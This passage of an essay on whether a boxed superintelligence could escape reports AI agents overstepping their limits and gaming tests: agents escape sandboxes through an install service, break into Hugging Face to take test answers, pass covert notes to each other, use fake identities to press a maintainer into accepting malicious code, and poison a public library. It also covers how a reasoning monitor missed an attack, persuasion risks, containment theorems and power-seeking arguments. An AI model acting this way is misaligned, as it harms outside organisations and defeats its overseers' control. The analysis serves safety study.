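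Nobody can safely extrapolate these trends to a superintelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication in which human psychology sets a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded, which would apply to a superintelligence too. But in 1998 Yudkowsky worried about unfamiliar attacks that exploit how the brain works. Today's models change opinions largely by doing something people already do, supplying many claims, but faster, so experiments on them can neither confirm nor rule out a different kind of persuasion.

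### People who took an AI's side unasked

Brown predicted in 1998 that a boxed AI would persuade its testers, go to court and win over the public. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose work included testing the chatbot LaMDA for offensive output, became convinced that LaMDA was a person. He published conversations with it, told journalists that it was sentient, and said he had found it a lawyer at its request. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and dismissed him that July.

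LaMDA was much weaker than today's chatbots, and there is no sign that it was pursuing a plan. Yet one tester's sincere belief was enough to bring in a lawyer and the press, much as Brown had expected. The rest of Google was not persuaded, and the company kept control of the system. The case supports both Brown's view of individual testers and the reply that an institution can be harder to persuade than its individual members.

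Public campaigns have since attracted many more people. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, describes supporters still campaigning in October. One had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that it could survive without OpenAI running it. If the keepers of a boxed AI published its weights, they would be releasing it, since anyone with suitable computers could then run a copy.

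Brown expected people to see the AI as a slave in need of freedom, but the recent campaigners often defend their own interests. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) concerns a feature due to end on 11 December 2026, and argues that customers depend on it for work, education and accessibility. Either motive would put pressure on an AI's keepers to keep it available. But GPT-4o gained its supporters by talking directly with a huge number of people. A boxed AI would speak to only a handful of staff, and would have no such following unless its keepers gave outsiders access to it or published what it wrote.

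## Other organisations' systems and the escapes of 2026

Premise 3 applies to systems as well as people. A sandbox controls what a program does on one machine, but most useful machines exchange data with others, which have their own flaws and permissions. Suppose a flawless sandbox lets a program contact only one other computer but allows any request to it. That computer stores approved software and is allowed to fetch more from the internet. If a flaw in it lets the program take control of it, the program can reach the internet without doing anything its sandbox forbids.

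The safety of a sandbox therefore depends on every service it connects to, on passwords that strangers have left exposed elsewhere, and on whether the people who notice a problem tell those who can stop it. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models under test had acted against outsiders, and weaknesses in all three areas contributed.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

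In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software packages through an internal service that could fetch them from outside.

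The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took answers to the test they were supposed to be solving. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from late August, adds that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

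The models also entered four accounts at four services, using login details that people had left exposed in public. They only read data in two of the accounts, but they used the other two. This didn't require any flaw in the services' software, because a login page that works perfectly still admits anyone with the right password, just as a perfect sandbox allows anything on its list.

It is debatable whether OpenAI's sandbox failed. The company had tested it, and the models first got out through the package service, which the sandbox allowed them to use. But the isolation depended on that service working correctly, so the service was part of the trusted base even if nobody had listed it there. A proof like seL4's would need to cover every service that a boxed AI may contact. The isolation as a whole was far from perfect, since the models later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's machines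 that supported the sandboxes.

Isolation between the models failed too. OpenAI was running many agents at once, most of them on separate tasks and with no permitted way to communicate. The agents began leaving notes for each other in the package service, which Lampson would have classed as a storage channel. The notes gave them a shared memory outside their sandboxes. The company concluded that pooling their discoveries made the agents much more capable than any single one. Testing one copy of an AI at a time could lead people to underestimate what many copies can do together.

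### Warnings inside OpenAI

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report, mentions an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and caused an outage. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, and the tests then resumed.

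The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They repaired a faulty service without realising that the models using it were already getting round their isolation. The agents soon found new ways to do both things the team had seen in May.

Brown had expected an AI to work on people through persuasion or bribery. According to OpenAI's account, nobody had to deceive or win over the staff, because those who had seen the warning signs worked in a different part of the company from those who needed to know about them. A plan that relies on human oversight has to cover what happens after somebody notices something strange.

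OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning on most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though by then the company had studied the incident and improved its monitoring. An early alert also helps only if somebody understands it and acts. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

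Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, stopped it, and made it public on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its models' part in it. A sandbox's surroundings therefore include people who can catch an AI as well as systems it can exploit. In this case, though, the staff caught the AI after it had reached private data.

### Modal's isolation and its customer's open door

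One episode within the same incident comes closer to Brown's thought experiment. Modal Labs rents out computing power, including sandboxes for running code. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had exploited a security gap in one Modal customer's code. The customer had left open an internet address that let anyone run programs in its sandboxes without logging in.

An agent found the address that a Modal customer had left open, ran its own code there, and gained a base for further activity. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that "Modal's platform or isolation were not compromised in anyway" (Willison (2026) reproduces the full statement). If Bubna is right, the sandbox confined the code to the customer's part of the platform, as it was meant to. Better isolation would not have stopped the agent from running its code there, because the customer's settings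 let strangers choose what code to run.

Bubna speaks for a company that sells isolation, so he has an interest in this version of events. But it fits OpenAI's account, in which the weakness was in an application that a customer hosted on Modal. The law firm Lowenstein's advice to companies, *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, also attributes the exposure to the customer's configuration and treats the distinction as important.

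The case still differs from Brown's thought experiment, because this agent came to Modal's sandbox from outside after getting past OpenAI's defences. There is also no evidence that it seriously tried to break Modal's isolation, and it had no need to. The episode shows that harm can occur even when isolation is sound, but it provides little evidence of how strong Modal's isolation was.

Modal could not prevent such mistakes simply by banning addresses that anyone can use without logging in, because every public website is one. A hosting company also cannot easily tell which customers meant to allow open access.

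### The maintainer in the UK test

OpenAI's agents mainly attacked machines, but in a British test the same month, a model also tried deceiving people. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave them internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

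UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations, which the test did not call for. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

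These rates are specific to one difficult task with unusual settings. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent pursuing one plan, so they are not independent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who run the project and decide which changes to accept, to approve its code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment meant for such material, so a sandbox in the outside world helped to limit the harm.

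The maintainer was in a very different position from a gatekeeper. A laboratory can choose its gatekeepers, warn them, and tell them never to act alone, but it cannot do this for every stranger an AI might contact. Those strangers do not know that an AI's confinement depends on them. However, maintainers routinely check code from people they have never met, which prepares them well for this kind of approach. We cannot infer from one refusal how often other maintainers would refuse. UK AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

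An agent has also put pressure on a maintainer outside a test. Anthropic (2026), in a post on its alignment research, describes an earlier case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

UK AISI stressed that no agent had escaped from its sandbox. None had tried to escape or to attack the institute's own systems, and all the harmful activity went over an internet connection the institute had provided. Here too, the isolation worked as configured, but the configuration allowed the harmful activity. The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

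In October, the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the models' conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often kept attacking in cases where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

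### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led others to check their past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had mistakenly left them connected.

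Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of test runs but missed some relevant ones. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, and an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for an AI to review. In its September assessment, the company reported that it had found no further incident as serious as the four. By then it had also asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

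The figure of four incidents in 481 million records does not measure how well sandboxes work, because most of those records came from runs in which the model had no reason to attack anybody or no way to reach the internet. A better estimate would count only runs where a model faced a hard task and had a possible way out, but Anthropic does not give that number. The UK test came closer to those conditions, and its incident rate was far higher.

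The worst of Anthropic's incidents also shows how one organisation's mistake can affect many others. Mythos 5 put a harmful package into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used access from one of them to enter a security company's database. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test or could have known that the partner's connection was open.

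Anthropic later ran its monitoring systems on the records. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. If automatic guards replaced human ones, as has been proposed, any guard that read an AI's output would still be a recipient of that output and could misinterpret it.

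Other companies also had incidents that summer. OpenAI paused a different unreleased model after it left a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that Meta had also accidentally connected a test to the internet.

### Ordinary mistakes or support for the argument

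People who followed these disclosures disagreed about how to interpret them. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators had lumped different failures together. The main cases do differ in which boundary failed.

| Who ran the test | Internet access the testers intended | How the models came to act outside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only through a service for installing software | They exploited flaws in the service |
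| Anthropic's partner | None | The partner had left the internet connected |
| UK AISI | Open access | The settings allowed it |

Martin saw the same failure in each incident. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. On this view, the incidents were ordinary security mistakes with well-known remedies. Willison (2026), discussing the institute's technical paper, was not surprised by the UK result, because the testers had turned the internet on and the filters off. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the partner had cut the tests off from the internet as intended.

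OpenAI's tests after the incident are good evidence for this reading. They measured how often a model tried to compromise the company's systems during the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. These safeguards already existed, though part of the reduction depends on the model following instructions.

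Some observers also doubted the companies' motives for speaking so dramatically. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, who called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells AI may benefit from making its models look powerful. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI accepted responsibility for it, so OpenAI's statement is not the only evidence that it happened.

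Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the attack as the first publicly known case of an AI system designing and carrying out such an operation by itself, and complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objected to dismissing predictions about AI as requiring "magic". It recalled that sceptics had once said the same about developments that companies later achieved by normal means.

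The two readings are less opposed than they look. Premise 3 requires only that the surroundings have weaknesses somebody could exploit, and a misconfigured test is such a weakness even if a competent engineer could have prevented it. An AI that could count on finding an open address and an old password would not need exotic physics or secret laws of persuasion. Attributing the incidents to ordinary misconfiguration would weaken the argument only if organisations could reliably stop making such mistakes.

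OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all employ people who work on dangerous AI, yet all four had trouble within a short period, for different reasons. Fixing OpenAI's package service, for example, would not have disconnected the tests that Anthropic's partner ran from the internet. But part of the cause was a habit these organisations can change, that of leaving old security decisions in place as models improve. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it had not revisited the decision quickly enough. Tests set up since the summer will be better evidence of how much these organisations can improve.

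The incidents support the weak conclusion (a good sandbox is not enough) better than the strong one (no box can work), because they involved neither a perfect sandbox nor a superintelligence. A superintelligence would be far more capable than these models, but a developer who took the danger seriously could also build a much better box than any of these, and the incidents do not show which improvement would matter more. No one has really tested Atkins's secure room, which has no outside connection. The nearest case is Anthropic's, where the test setup had an internet connection that the testers did not intend.

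The models also had an unusually wide output channel. Unlike an oracle AI, they could run programs and send data to other machines, and their task was to break into software. The UK agent's messages to the maintainer are the closest these cases come to the text window in the original argument, and that attempt failed.

### Responses to the incidents

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Leaders of other AI companies also pressed OpenAI for an explanation (Fortune, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report in August.

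The Record reported that the disclosures led policymakers to ask who is liable, what companies must reveal and whether their containment is adequate. Existing law gives no clear answer on liability. Hutchins pointed out that hacking is a crime when somebody does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended any attack on Hugging Face. In the United States, the congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. Forkast reported that Lieu cited the UK findings on 6 August as a reason to pass it before the end of the year.

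The testers mostly responded by limiting the channels out of their sandboxes and monitoring them more closely. UK AISI now requires a reason for each decision to grant internet access, and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic set conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI is building its networks so that compromising one machine or service is not enough to reach the internet. It also requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

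OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models to strengthen its security, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company described the cost and the delay to its research as significant. Yudkowsky's worry about less careful rivals applies here, because a developer can lose months making its sandboxes safer and none of these measures obliges its competitors to wait.

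## What the argument assumes about the AI's ability and aims

The models in the 2026 incidents got past ordinary defences without being superintelligent. To show that a superintelligence could get past a carefully built box, the argument needs premise 4, that it could find and use weaknesses in whoever receives its output, and premise 5, that it would have reason to. Nobody can test premise 4 directly, so its defenders mostly reason about what a faster or cleverer mind could do.

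### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or binding them with rules. Vinge asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" within a few years of their own time that would happen to set them free.

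At that ratio, the prisoner could spend ten years on one message while just over five minutes pass outside. A laboratory looking for the same weaknesses in advance would need about 19,000 people working for a year to match the thinking the prisoner does in one week of outside time.

But the ratio also means that new information arrives slowly from the prisoner's point of view. If a master takes one minute to write a reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for it. Speed helps the prisoner plan from existing knowledge, but it helps much less with learning by trial and error what a particular master will fall for.

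Vinge doubted that speed was the most important difference. He called a fast human-like mind "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If it would not, a fast human mind would never reach an insight beyond humans either. His prisoner therefore gets out only if a patient human could have found the way, which may well be the case, since people do talk their way past guards. Vinge expected the first superintelligences to be followed by something profoundly different from a fast human, but he found it hard to describe such a mind, and we can learn little from his story about the house about what it could do.

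### Outwitting something smarter

In October 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list discussed keeping an AI in a simulated world to keep it from knowing about its keepers. Yudkowsky replied that an AI twice as smart as he was would notice that it was running on a computer and that somebody had designed it, then work out what its makers were like and why they might confine an AI. He said it could tease them with hints until they talked to it, or find arguments that would inevitably make them let it out. "You really can't outwit something that's smarter than you are," he wrote, and asked whether a nineteenth-century scientist could have worked out the necessary precautions.

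Anders Sandberg (1999), another member of the list, answered the next day: "Ever tried to rear children? Outwitting goes both ways." Yudkowsky replied that somebody had tried to rear him, and that in his experience the outwitting went only one way.

Sandberg's example refutes the sentence he was answering. Small children sometimes get round their parents, who know far more than they do, so the more capable side does not win every contest. Two months later, Yudkowsky forecast that he "might" have a fair fight with an AI four times as intelligent as himself, which also fits badly with what he had told Sandberg. But occasional wins are little comfort to a gatekeeper, because one loss may be enough to let the AI out.

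The example also suggests a better defence. Parents keep medicine away from a toddler by putting it on a high shelf, which doesn't require outwitting the child. Similarly, an AI's keepers have to outwit it only where their safety depends on judging what it tells them.

Sandberg's second objection was that an AI might have no reason, from what it observed inside the sandbox, to believe in a world outside. He imagined one running on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The simplest explanation of everything it observed would be the grid itself. Yudkowsky answered that this explanation would be incomplete because it would leave out where the grid came from. He also admitted that his reasoning assumed our own world does things no computer could do, and that it would fail if this were false.

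An AI needs information about its keepers before it can exploit them, and intelligence cannot always make up for missing information. But today's language models would not have to deduce that keepers exist, because they learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about boxed AIs.

### Tasks that intelligence cannot solve

Some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. The essay *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even the best possible player cannot beat someone who makes no mistakes. It also argues that no chemist, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with chemical reactions.

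Other tasks are impossible because the AI lacks the necessary information. If a keeper tosses a coin twenty times where the AI cannot observe it, the AI has one chance in 1,048,576 of guessing the whole sequence, and thinking harder will not improve the odds.

We can therefore split premise 4 into two parts:

*chance that the AI could get out = chance that a usable way out exists × chance that the AI finds it, if it exists*

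If a usable way out of the box exists, more intelligence can raise the AI's chance of finding it almost to 1, but it cannot raise the chance that one exists, which depends on the box, the keepers and what the AI knows. If that chance is 30%, even an AI that always finds a way out when there is one has only a 30% chance of escaping.

Critics of boxing argue that the first factor is close to 1 because the world is so complicated. The essay *Rich domain* calls a setting "rich" if people cannot search through all the best strategies in it and cannot use its known rules to show that a given result is impossible. It places tic-tac-toe on paper at the simple end of its scale and the human brain, the internet and the real world at the rich end. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that every game and every computer is part of the real world. A player who cannot win at tic-tac-toe might pay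 a bystander to punch the opponent, and an AI that cannot guess the coin tosses might get the keeper to read them out.

*Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. They might suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but they would not think of air conditioning. Even if they saw the blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because it relies on physical laws they had never heard of. Keepers who list every danger they can imagine may likewise miss those that rely on physical laws they don't know.

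This is a good reason to distrust such lists, but the comparison leaves out the parts an inventor needs. An engineer locked in a tenth-century cell could not cool it without pipes, a motor and electricity, however well she understood them. She would have to persuade her jailers to fetch them. If the hardware is sound, an AI with only a text channel can likewise achieve things only through what its readers do. The case for premise 4 then rests on human psychology, where, as the essay points out, newly discovered weaknesses have often surprised people.

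*Strong uncontainability* leaves open how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that they had contained an AI in a sandbox without a rich output channel. It asks whether the figure is "more like 20% or 80%".

### A theorem about harmful programs

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, the 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, seems to replace these rough judgements with a proof. It builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. People can often do this for a particular program, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and input.

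The reason is that, for any such procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The program would run for ever if the result was "it stops" and stop if the result was "it runs for ever", so either result would be wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure called *Harm* can take any program and any input and always say correctly whether running them would harm people.
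2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*, without knowing whether *T* will stop.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something that harms people.
4. *HaltHarm* harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs for ever.
5. Ask *Harm* about *HaltHarm*, without running it. The answer reveals whether *T* stops.
6. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since nothing can do that, *Harm* cannot exist.

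To apply this to AI, the paper calls a superintelligence "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The paper assumes that a superintelligence can run any program and takes in information as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, perfect control would require *Harm*, so containment in this sense is impossible.

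### Why the theorem does not rule out a box

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must work on all programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". A box does not need such a checker.

The paper's definition of containment requires keepers to block everything harmful and allow everything harmless. A keeper who refuses to run any program prevents all the harm without predicting anything. A keeper who allows only a short list of approved actions can also prevent a great deal of harm, though this blocks some harmless actions too. Both fail the definition only because they are too strict. Similarly, nobody can predict for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can make a program stop after an hour by switching off the computer.

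The proof also depends on isolation. In step 3, *T* could be any program, including a dangerous one, so step 4 fails unless running *T* is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof, is isolated from the external world. Using the theorem to show that isolation is impossible would therefore contradict one of the proof's assumptions.

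Finally, an impossibility result about all programs does not rule out proofs about particular ones. The seL4 proofs concern one small kernel, and they hold for whatever program runs on it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can verify restricted kinds of program, but reply that a superintelligence with powerful sensors and the whole world as its input would not be that kind of program. This is a serious objection to proving that the AI itself is harmless, but it does not apply to a proof about the sandbox. The reply also assumes that the AI has powerful sensors, and much of the purpose of a sandbox is to take them away.

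The same distinction appears in work on proving that an AI does what its makers intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that contains a copy of its own checker and misbehaves whenever the checker approves of it, so no checker can be right about every AI. The paper then describes a design that avoids the problem, in which a judging program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any AI that is certain to finish its answer. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), recommends building safety into an AI's design instead of trying to test for it afterwards.

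Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. Keepers who want to filter a superintelligence's advice face the same difficulty, and solving the halting problem would not remove it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility results to AIs that rewrite themselves. He allows that people might verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no general procedure can determine whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. This is a good reason not to rely on a certificate issued to an earlier version of an AI. It doesn't weaken the guarantee of a perfect sandbox, which also covers anything the AI might turn itself into. Gumbau Mezquita counts boxing among the strategies that remain available but have drawbacks, such as making the system less general.

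*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, uses related theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. The AI's keepers can accept some unpredictability if they can tolerate every output the sandbox permits, as they may when the AI can only choose which of two lamps to light.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* concludes that people judging whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive." This practical conclusion is much milder than the paper's title, and a defender of boxing could accept it.

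### Why most goals favour getting out

Premise 5 rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for this in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI in a box could often do more of these things outside it.

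The AI's goals need not be selfish. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because somebody dies of it every 3.5 seconds. At that rate, about 25,000 people die during each day of delay. In Russell's story, the AI gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. If access to outside laboratories would speed up the search for a cure, even a well-meaning AI would have a reason to want it.

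Researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour seeking power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that works by counting possible goals. In a simple case, an agent can either shut itself down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose among three others. If the agent is equally likely to rank the four outcomes in any order, its favourite is in the room three times out of four, so most such agents would avoid shutting down.

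Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its actual goals, and knowing what most other goals would favour may reveal little about those. He also shows that counting outcomes can give odd results. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown outcome with a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The same reasoning suggests that most agents would then go and count sheep. If a sophisticated agent would see no real difference between counting sheep and being switched off, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what it would do.

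An agent may also find something useful without going after it. Thorstad would find extra money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might have similar scruples about leaving its sandbox.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results. An AI that could leave its sandbox and return at will, without losing anything by it, would keep every option it had inside and gain new ones, so leaving could not make it worse off by its own standards, whatever its goals were.

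Many choices are harder to compare. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can control a lottery with ten possible outcomes in either of two ways. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can raise one outcome's chance to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules one outcome out | Chance of success if it makes one outcome likelier |
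|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To get one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

Which kind of control is more useful depends on the agent's goals, so we cannot predict its choice without knowing something about them.

Whether an AI has reason to attempt an escape also depends on its chance of success, because its keepers may switch it off if it fails. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and staying in the box and doing its job is worth 90. Trying makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%. If the job is worth only 20, a chance just above 20% is enough. Keepers can therefore weaken the motive to escape by making the box a good place to pursue the AI's goals, or by making attempts likely to fail.

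This calculation links the two premises, because an AI that is better at getting out has more reason to try. Tarsney similarly thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and least predictive for agents in a world where nobody can gain it. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of the idea but concedes that knowing a motive's direction but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

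### An AI that cares only about its task

An AI might have no goals beyond its current task. Drexler, whose confinement plan Vinge had criticized, developed this possibility in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described superintelligent-level AI as a collection of services guided by concrete human goals rather than a single agent with its own plans. Once a service has translated a contract, for example, it has no further goal that survival or more computing power would help it achieve, so premise 5 may not apply to it.

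The incident at OpenAI shows that a narrow task is not enough to remove the motive. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said its models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Its fuller account in August named cheating on the test as a primary cause. OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

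When these models could not get a score within the rules, they tried to get it by other means, which did not require a wish for freedom. An AI can put unlimited effort into a narrow task. If Drexler's contract translator would do anything to make its translation one per cent more accurate, it too might have a use for access to outside systems.

OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This looks like instrumental convergence, but training had rewarded similar probing, so the agents may have been repeating a habit instead of working out what would be useful. Their task was also to break into software, so attacking another system was close to what they were already doing. An AI answering questions about chemistry would have less reason to attack one.

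Thorstad has more confidence in language models because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about a plan is weak evidence of how it will behave, as the replays of the UK test showed.

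Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AIs will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and the July incident does not establish that claim. The argument about boxing makes a weaker assumption, that the AI has a reason to cause serious effects outside its box, and a badly chosen score can give it one.

### If the premises are only probable

Neither premise is certain. The first figure in each row below is the assumed chance that a superintelligence could get out of a particular box, and the second is the assumed chance that it would try if it could.

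| Could get out | Would try if it could | Gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

The weak conclusion, that a perfect sandbox is not enough, holds in every row. Calling a sandbox "enough" implies a guarantee of safety, which even a 1% chance of disaster rules out. Tarsney makes a similar point about motives, writing that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

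The strong conclusion, that no box can work, is not justified. It would require figures close to 100% for every possible box, including one that gives only ten-bit answers to carefully chosen questions. Nothing in Vinge's story, the exchange with Sandberg or the theorem supports figures that high.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue for the strong conclusion on different grounds: every security system eventually fails, and a single failure with a superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery. But a system may last a long time before it fails. A box with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 5% chance of failing within five years, and about 63% within a century. Keepers who need the box only until they find a better way to make the AI safe might reasonably accept a 5% risk.

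The same arithmetic is less comforting when many organisations each have a box. If a hundred of them each run a superintelligence with a 1% chance of getting out, and the chances are independent, each could honestly call its own box 99% safe, but the chance that at least one superintelligence gets out is also about 63%.

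## Box designs that allow for fallible people

Several box designs can make a superintelligence less likely to get out even if its gatekeepers can be fooled. Some remove the AI's reason to affect the outside world, and others limit which of its outputs people see or what any one person can do for it.

### A sealed room with the operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that shuts a human operator in a sealed room with the AI. The AI runs on an isolated computer in the wall of the room and prints text on a screen. The operator enters replies and gives the AI a reward between 0 and 1 after each exchange. The AI tries to earn as much reward as it can, but only within the current episode, a session with a fixed number of exchanges. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before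 the door opens, and every remaining exchange earns 0.

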